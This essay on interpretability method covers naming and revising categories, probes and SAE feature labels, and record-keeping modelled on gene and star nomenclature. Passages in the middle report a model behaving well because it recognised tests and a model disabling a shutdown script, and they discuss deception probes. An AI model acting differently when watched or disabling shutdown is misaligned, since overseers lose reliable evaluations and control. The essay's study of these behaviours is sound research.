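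For "deception" in a language model, the procedure might start with lies told on instruction, flattering agreement with a user's mistake, bluffs in a game, and true statements chosen to mislead. Grouping these by their activations would probably separate flattery from the rest, because probes trained on other kinds of falsehood have failed to detect it. An auditor who wants to know whether users end up with false beliefs would group flattery, lies to users and misleading truths together, and might leave out bluffs. Both groupings are reasonable, and the auditor could use the wider category in a report while training separate probes for the groups within it.

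### Categories from SAEs and categories from probes

Probes impose the researcher's categories, while SAEs propose categories that nobody had to choose beforehand.

Training an SAE partly addresses the reification objection, because it favours the description with the fewest active latents among those that fit the activations equally well. But researchers chose this criterion, and as the "blue square" example showed, it can favour one latent for a compound over separate latents for its parts.

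Better data can sometimes settle the matter. Joshi and colleagues describe sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of texts that differ in a few unknown concepts. Under certain assumptions, the method provably recovers those concepts. But it can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in the pairs. A researcher who wants to derive a category from data therefore has to make sure that it varies independently of related concepts, which requires some idea of what those concepts are.

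### Concept frustration

Sometimes a category from the data doesn't fit easily among the ones people already use. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, propose a way to detect this. They imagine a navigator who believes the earth is flat and tracks position by distance from the North and South Poles. The navigator expects that moving towards one pole means moving away from the other. But because the earth is round, diving into the ocean brings the navigator closer to both, which makes no sense without a third concept, depth.

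Their test compares two known concepts, A and B, with a direction C from an SAE. The three are "frustrated" if

sign of sim(A, B) ≠ sign of [sim(A, C) × sim(B, C)]

where sim is a similarity between −1 and 1. Suppose all three similarities are −0.4, as they might be for the two distances and depth. A and B are opposed, but both are also opposed to C, and the product of their similarities to C is +0.16. The signs differ, so the three are frustrated, with a strength of 0.16.

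Ordinary cosine similarity didn't work well for this, so Parisini and colleagues weight directions by how much they matter to a prediction task. They train a separate classifier on the activations and calculate

F = average of p(1 − p) g gᵀ

Here p is the classifier's predicted probability and g is the direction in activation space that raises its output fastest. Cases near p = 0.5 count most, because small changes there are most likely to change the answer. The similarity of two directions u and v is uᵀFv, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. In 50 simulations of each world, frustration was higher on the round earth than on the flat one by this measure, but did not differ significantly by the ordinary measure.

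They also tested the measure on real data, using concept bottleneck models, which first predict a few human-chosen concepts and then base their answer only on those. One task was to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines. Positive and negative sentiment were inversely correlated, but both were positively correlated with a third concept, the intensity of the sentiment. The other task was to tell gulls from terns in photographs, with white upperparts and a gull-like shape as the known concepts and a solid wing pattern as the third.

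In each task, they trained one model with only the first two concepts and another with all three, then used the same SAE to compare them. Adding the third concept reduced the frustration between the first two, so it changed how the model represented them. The sarcasm result suggests that "positive" and "negative" shouldn't be named as opposite ends of one "sentiment" scale, since a headline can be high in both.

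The evidence is still thin. Both real tasks gave p = 0.0488, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and the ten comparisons behind each figure came from models that shared most of their training data. More importantly, the researchers already knew the third concepts and had left them out on purpose. The tests show that the measure responds when someone restores a missing concept, but not that it can help anyone find a concept they didn't already have.

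Frustration can also occur without a new concept. If A and B have equal length and a similarity of −0.5, their sum has a similarity of +0.5 to each of them. The three are frustrated with a strength of 0.25, even though the sum contains nothing beyond A and B. Parisini and colleagues checked that each of their third concepts helped to predict the answer independently of the other two. Anyone who uses frustration to search for new concepts would need to do the same.

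### Judging categories by whether they work

Categories can also be chosen for a purpose and judged by whether they help achieve it. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) explain why their team at Google DeepMind gave up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They now judge their work by proxy tasks, which can be measured on current models and stand in for a larger goal, such as detecting a model that schemes against its developers.

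The main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, largely because it recognised the tests and behaved well in them. When researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, often measuring progress by how accurately a sparse set of features could reconstruct activations, but found it hard to say what an improvement meant. They learned more from proxy tasks, which showed that one of their predictions was mostly false: probes built from a few SAE features would work better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar data. They concluded that SAEs are good for discovering things nobody was looking for, but that someone who already knows what to study should build a dataset for it.

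Researchers can sometimes find a better category without looking inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems, which looked like "shutdown resistance". Researchers read its written reasoning and found that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When they told it that shutdown took priority over the maths, it always complied, which we would expect from "confusion about priorities" but not from "shutdown resistance".

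Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy doesn't show what the researchers have identified. Such success justifies a wider conclusion only if it rules out other explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. In their view, the SAE probes failed on unfamiliar data because the training data didn't determine which features should carry over.

In the Sonnet audit, the rise in misbehaviour from 0% to 8% is consistent with the direction representing either evaluation awareness or caution in general, because a less cautious model would misbehave more whether or not it suspected a test. To separate these explanations, researchers could subtract the direction in situations that the model takes to be real. If misbehaviour rose just as much there, "caution" would be the better name, and the 8% would no longer be a good estimate of how the model behaves when it isn't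 being watched.

Nanda and colleagues recognise part of this danger. They warn that a lie detector could score very well on a benchmark by catching only explicit statements such as "I should lie now", and they advise researchers to keep testing their proxies on different data. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* agrees with their general approach but objects that they don't explain how researchers would notice when a proxy stops tracking the goal.

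Choosing new categories to suit a purpose can also be too restrictive. In the discussion below the post, one researcher argues that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be useful for. Nanda and colleagues accept that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but think too many already do.

The two sides disagree less about using a direction than about naming it. An auditor can use the direction from the Sonnet audit to expose hidden misbehaviour while calling it "the direction subtracted in the audit". Calling it "evaluation awareness" requires the further evidence that Joshi and colleagues ask for. They also let the amount of evidence depend on the purpose. A representation in which a flat boundary separates the classes is enough for classifying texts. Steering requires the right group of directions, and editing a particular piece of knowledge requires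 the individual directions within the group.

Philosophers call the deliberate redesign of a concept for a purpose conceptual engineering. In machine learning, a program usually also has to be able to apply the redesigned concept to thousands of examples. A good everyday definition of a lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes to mislead. No program can directly check what a model believes or intends, so researchers have trained lie probes on a narrower definition that counts only lies told on instruction.

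Ease of computation alone is a poor reason to choose a category, since "ends in s" is easier to compute than "plural". Researchers can use a working definition of a lie that a program can apply, and keep the fuller definition for a small set of difficult cases that people judge by hand. If the program's answers differ from those judgements, researchers can revise the working definition without changing what they mean by "lie".

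## Recording a revision so that earlier findings stay usable

When researchers revise their working definition of a lie, the word "lie" in already published results still has the old meaning. In other cases, researchers give the same thing a new name. Either way, later readers need to know what a name meant when someone used it.

Suppose an audit in March reports that a model's "deception" feature was inactive in 500 transcripts. In June, someone discovers that the feature responds only to stories about con artists and relabels it "fictional swindlers". The audit still sounds reassuring, but a reader who looks up "deception" to check it will find nothing, or will find another feature that received the label later and assume the auditors used that one.

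Monitoring has a similar problem when people choose the features by searching for words in the labels. If someone relabels the whole dictionary with a newer language model, the same search will return different features. The number of alerts may then jump even though the monitored model hasn't changed.

### Human genes

The HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee (HGNC) gives every human gene a short symbol, a descriptive name and a numbered ID. Seal, Braschi and colleagues (2025) report in *Genenames.org* that the committee had named 44,476 genes by September 2025. When the committee changes a symbol, the ID stays the same. *Guidelines for Human Gene Nomenclature*, by Bruford, Braschi and colleagues, says that the ID belongs to the gene's sequence and changes only in extreme cases, such as when one gene turns out to be two.

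The database also keeps previous symbols, withdrawn symbols and aliases (unofficial symbols that people use), and a public tool checks any symbol against all of them. The committee avoids reusing withdrawn symbols because reuse would make old papers seem to be about the wrong gene.

The committee used to hold that "gene nomenclature should evolve with new technology". It became more cautious once doctors and patients started using the symbols too, because it can't tell all of them about a change. The 2021 edition of *Genenames.org* warns that a changed symbol could lead to a wrong diagnosis. The committee has now marked 3,581 genes as "stable", meaning it doesn't intend to change their symbols again.

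Before marking a gene as stable, the committee checks whether its symbol is misleading or offensive, how widely people use it, and whether it causes trouble in searches or data files. These examples show how it has decided:

| Before | After | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| BVES, "blood vessel epicardial substance" | POPDC1 | The gene isn't specifically active in blood vessels |
| C20orf27, a placeholder | ADISSP | Researchers learned what the gene does |
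| RNASEN | DROSHA | Most people already used the new symbol |
| MARCH1 | MARCHF1 | Microsoft Excel turned the old symbol into a date |
| EP300, "E1A binding protein p300" | EP300, "EP300 lysine acetyltransferase" | The symbol could stay, but the name could be more informative |

The committee renamed 27 genes because Excel converted symbols such as "MARCH1" to dates. *The importance of being the HGNC* cites a study that found such errors in roughly 20% of published datasets. Feature labels could cause similar problems, because people find features by searching the label text. For example, a search for "deception" might return a feature labelled "honest answers, no deception".

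The gene symbol EP300 is the most useful precedent for naming features. People can keep using the same symbol in papers and databases while the committee updates its description.

### The Gene Ontology

The Gene Ontology is a shared vocabulary of about 40,000 terms for what genes do. Biologists annotate a gene by linking it to a term. These terms resemble feature labels more than gene symbols do, because a term is a category whose boundaries can be in the wrong place.

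*The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that the ontology gained 768 terms and lost 4,173, about a tenth of the total, between November 2022 and July 2025. The editors mark a removed term as obsolete instead of deleting it and, where possible, record which term replaces it. They also merged terms until 2022, and *The Gene Ontology resource* counts 752 mergers in an earlier two-year period.

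Some replacements are simple. *Understanding how and why the Gene Ontology and its annotations evolve* gives the example of "apoptosis inhibitor activity" (apoptosis is a form of cell death). The ontology listed this term as something a molecule does, but it described a biological process, so the editors replaced it with "negative regulation of apoptotic process". Any gene that fitted the old term also fitted the new one.

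Other replacements take much more work. Editors retired "methylated histone binding" and related terms because they didn't capture why the binding mattered. Histones are the proteins that DNA wraps around, and methylation is a chemical mark on them. The new terms distinguish proteins that add these marks, read them or remove them. Each old annotation recorded only that a protein binds to a marked histone, so curators had to review more than 2,000 of them by hand.

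*OnEX* describes a program that can move annotations from an outdated term to its replacement. But when a term is split into several, someone has to go back to the evidence to choose among them. Similarly, when feature names are merged, a reader can substitute the new name in every old paper, but when a name is split, the reader has to work out from each paper's methods which new name applies.

*The Vertebrate Breed Ontology*, a vocabulary for animal breeds, has a good template for retired terms. Its editors keep the ID, mark it as deprecated, and record the reason and a link to the discussion. If they merged the term into another, they add the other term's ID.

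Changes to the Gene Ontology can alter the results of analyses that use it, so Aleksander and colleagues ask users to cite the exact release. Papers that rely on feature labels could likewise cite the exact release of the labels they use.

### The spectral classes of stars

In the 1890s, Williamina Fleming at Harvard sorted stars by their spectra, the patterns of lines in their light, and gave the classes letters from A onwards. Annie Cannon later combined some classes, dropped others and arranged the main ones in the order O, B, A, F, G, K, M. AIP's *Harvard College Observatory* quotes Cannon's description of Fleming's system as "purely empirical", with no attempt to express temperature or stages of evolution. In the 1920s, Cecilia Payne showed that the classes in the sequence differ almost entirely in temperature.

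The explanation of why spectra differ changed, but the letters kept their meaning because astronomers still assigned them by looking at the spectrum. The International Astronomical Union's *Report of the Committee on Stellar Classification* (1922) made it a rule that the classification should describe the spectra, not the stars. Another rule was that astronomers should either keep a symbol with its old meaning or abandon it entirely.

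The committee applied these rules to some awkward cases:

- The colours of K5 stars suggested that the class was much closer to M than its number implied, so "K8" would have been a better name. The committee refused to change it, because existing catalogues used "K5". It recommended plotting giant K5 stars as if they were K8, which corrected the graphs without touching the catalogues.
- "Early" and "late" stars got their names from a mistaken theory of how stars age. The committee kept the words because they were convenient, but stressed that they referred only to positions in the sequence.
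- The class Md turned out to include stars whose underlying spectrum wasn't M at all. The committee dropped the symbol.

A beginner may misunderstand "late", but a warning is enough because the word doesn't put any star in the wrong class. Md needed more than a warning because the class itself mixed different things.

### When to keep a poor feature name

Renaming a feature is more disruptive when more people use its name. If nobody has relied on an automatically generated label, researchers can replace it as freely as the HGNC replaces a placeholder gene name. A widely used name that is merely awkward should usually stay. For instance, "induction head" is a slightly odd name for a mechanism that needs two heads, but changing it now would make hundreds of papers harder to find.

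Researchers should change a misleading name that people act on, however popular it is. For example, they should rename a "deception" feature that auditors rely on if it misses most lies. The HGNC renamed the gene BVES for the same reason.

The astronomers' rule against giving an old symbol a new meaning applies especially to probes. If researchers retrain a "lie" probe to detect flattery as well, its scores no longer measure the same thing. The researchers should give the retrained probe a new name, or at least a version number that appears wherever its scores do.

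### What Neuronpedia records

Neuronpedia, the public feature database, has the equivalent of the HGNC's gene IDs. Its *SAE Features* explains that each ID combines the model, the SAE and the feature's number. Users can add labels, vote on them and leave comments, and some labels have a score of up to 100.

A feature's page on Neuronpedia typically lists the SAE file, the texts its examples come from, and the method and language model used to generate each automatic label. Some methods also have their own page, and the one for *np_acts-logits-general* links to a fixed version of the code.

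Neuronpedia displays two labels for feature 1536 in one GPT-2 SAE, but the page gives no reason to prefer either. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote "explanations or reasons given for events or situations", and GPT-4o mini wrote "the term 'explanation' in various contexts". Only the first label implies that the feature will be active on "because the road was icy". Testing the feature on a few sentences like this would show which label is better.

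Another item in GPT-2 has three unscored labels on Neuronpedia: one about the word "by" in sports reports, one about the titles of basketball games, and one about numbers and sports terms. Users uploaded two of them, and a language model wrote the third.

These pages don't show when a label was written or which label is current. Users could mention failed tests and exceptions in the comments, but the pages have no separate place for them. Readers also can't tell why a label is missing. For example, one feature on Neuronpedia has no label, although the words it promotes most are "dataset" and its variants. Perhaps nobody has tried to label it, or perhaps someone withdrew a bad label.

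### A model entry

This table follows the toy model's item 4312 through two revisions, with invented results.

| Field | March | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | toy@A:4312 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Instrument | SAE A, version 1; counts as active above 2.0; label by explainer X | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Current name | "Plural nouns" | "Plural words" | Unchanged |
| Strength of claim | Active on these words | Unchanged | Also affects the verb |
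| Scope | English web text | Unchanged | Effect on verbs tested only in short English sentences |
| Tests passed | Detection score of 0.82–0.86 on five samples | 0.90–0.93 on the same samples with the new name | Removing it changes "are" to "is" in 80 of 100 sentences; removing a random direction does so in 3 |
| Tests failed | None | The old name didn't predict activity on "they" and "several" | No effect in 20 sentences, 15 of them about "keys" |
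| Known exceptions | None known | None known | Inactive on "keys", where item 88 is active instead |
| Earlier names | None | "Plural nouns", March to July; too narrow | Unchanged |

The name changes in July because the feature responds to more than nouns. The researchers keep the name in October, even though they have found a serious gap at "keys", because the gap is a case of absorption and so comes from the SAE, not the model.

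The record also shows which earlier findings need correction. Suppose a paper in April estimated the number of plural nouns in children's stories by counting the feature's activations. Readers can see from the July entry that the count includes words like "they", and from the October entry that it misses "keys". A paper in May that only compared "dogs" with "dog" needs no correction. Both papers should cite the feature's identifier and the date of the entry they relied on, so that readers know which revisions came later.

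If the researchers retrain the SAE, the closest match to item 4312 might be item 977 in the new dictionary. Item 977 should get its own identifier and an entry that links to the old entry and records the similarity between the two directions. The old test results stay with 4312 until someone repeats the tests on 977.

Features differ most from genes in how hard they are to recover. Any laboratory can sequence a gene again, but item 4312 exists only in one SAE. Its identifier will be useless if nobody keeps a copy of that SAE and the model it was trained on.

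### What the records would cost

Neuronpedia lets users search more than 50 million features and other directions, and labelling on that scale is affordable. The research group EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with an open model or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At those rates, labelling 50 million would cost about $43,000 to $283,000.

Testing is more expensive. In the study of language-specific features, scoring cost about 8 cents per label, so scoring 50 million labels would cost over $4 million. If a person spent 20 minutes on each full entry, the work would take more than 8,000 years full-time. AI agents could do it much faster, but people would still have to check whether the agents had made the same mistakes as the models that wrote the labels.

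It makes more sense to keep two levels of record. One level can cover every feature and hold the identifier, instrument, labelling model, code version and date, which are easy to record because the pipeline already has them when it writes a label. At a kilobyte per feature, these records would take up 50 gigabytes, about 1% of the data Neuronpedia already hosts.

Only features that a paper, audit or monitor relies on need the full entry. If there were 1,000 of them, one person could write the entries in about two months. The HGNC similarly reviews disease-related genes first, and it has marked only about 8% of its genes "stable" so far.

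Even a full entry may not be useful for long, since companies replace their models often and each new model needs new SAEs. Writing one isn't worth the trouble for a feature that someone looked at once out of curiosity. But a safety report may remain the main evidence about a model for as long as people use it. Whoever first relies on a name in such a report should write the entry, because they should already have run most of the tests it requires.
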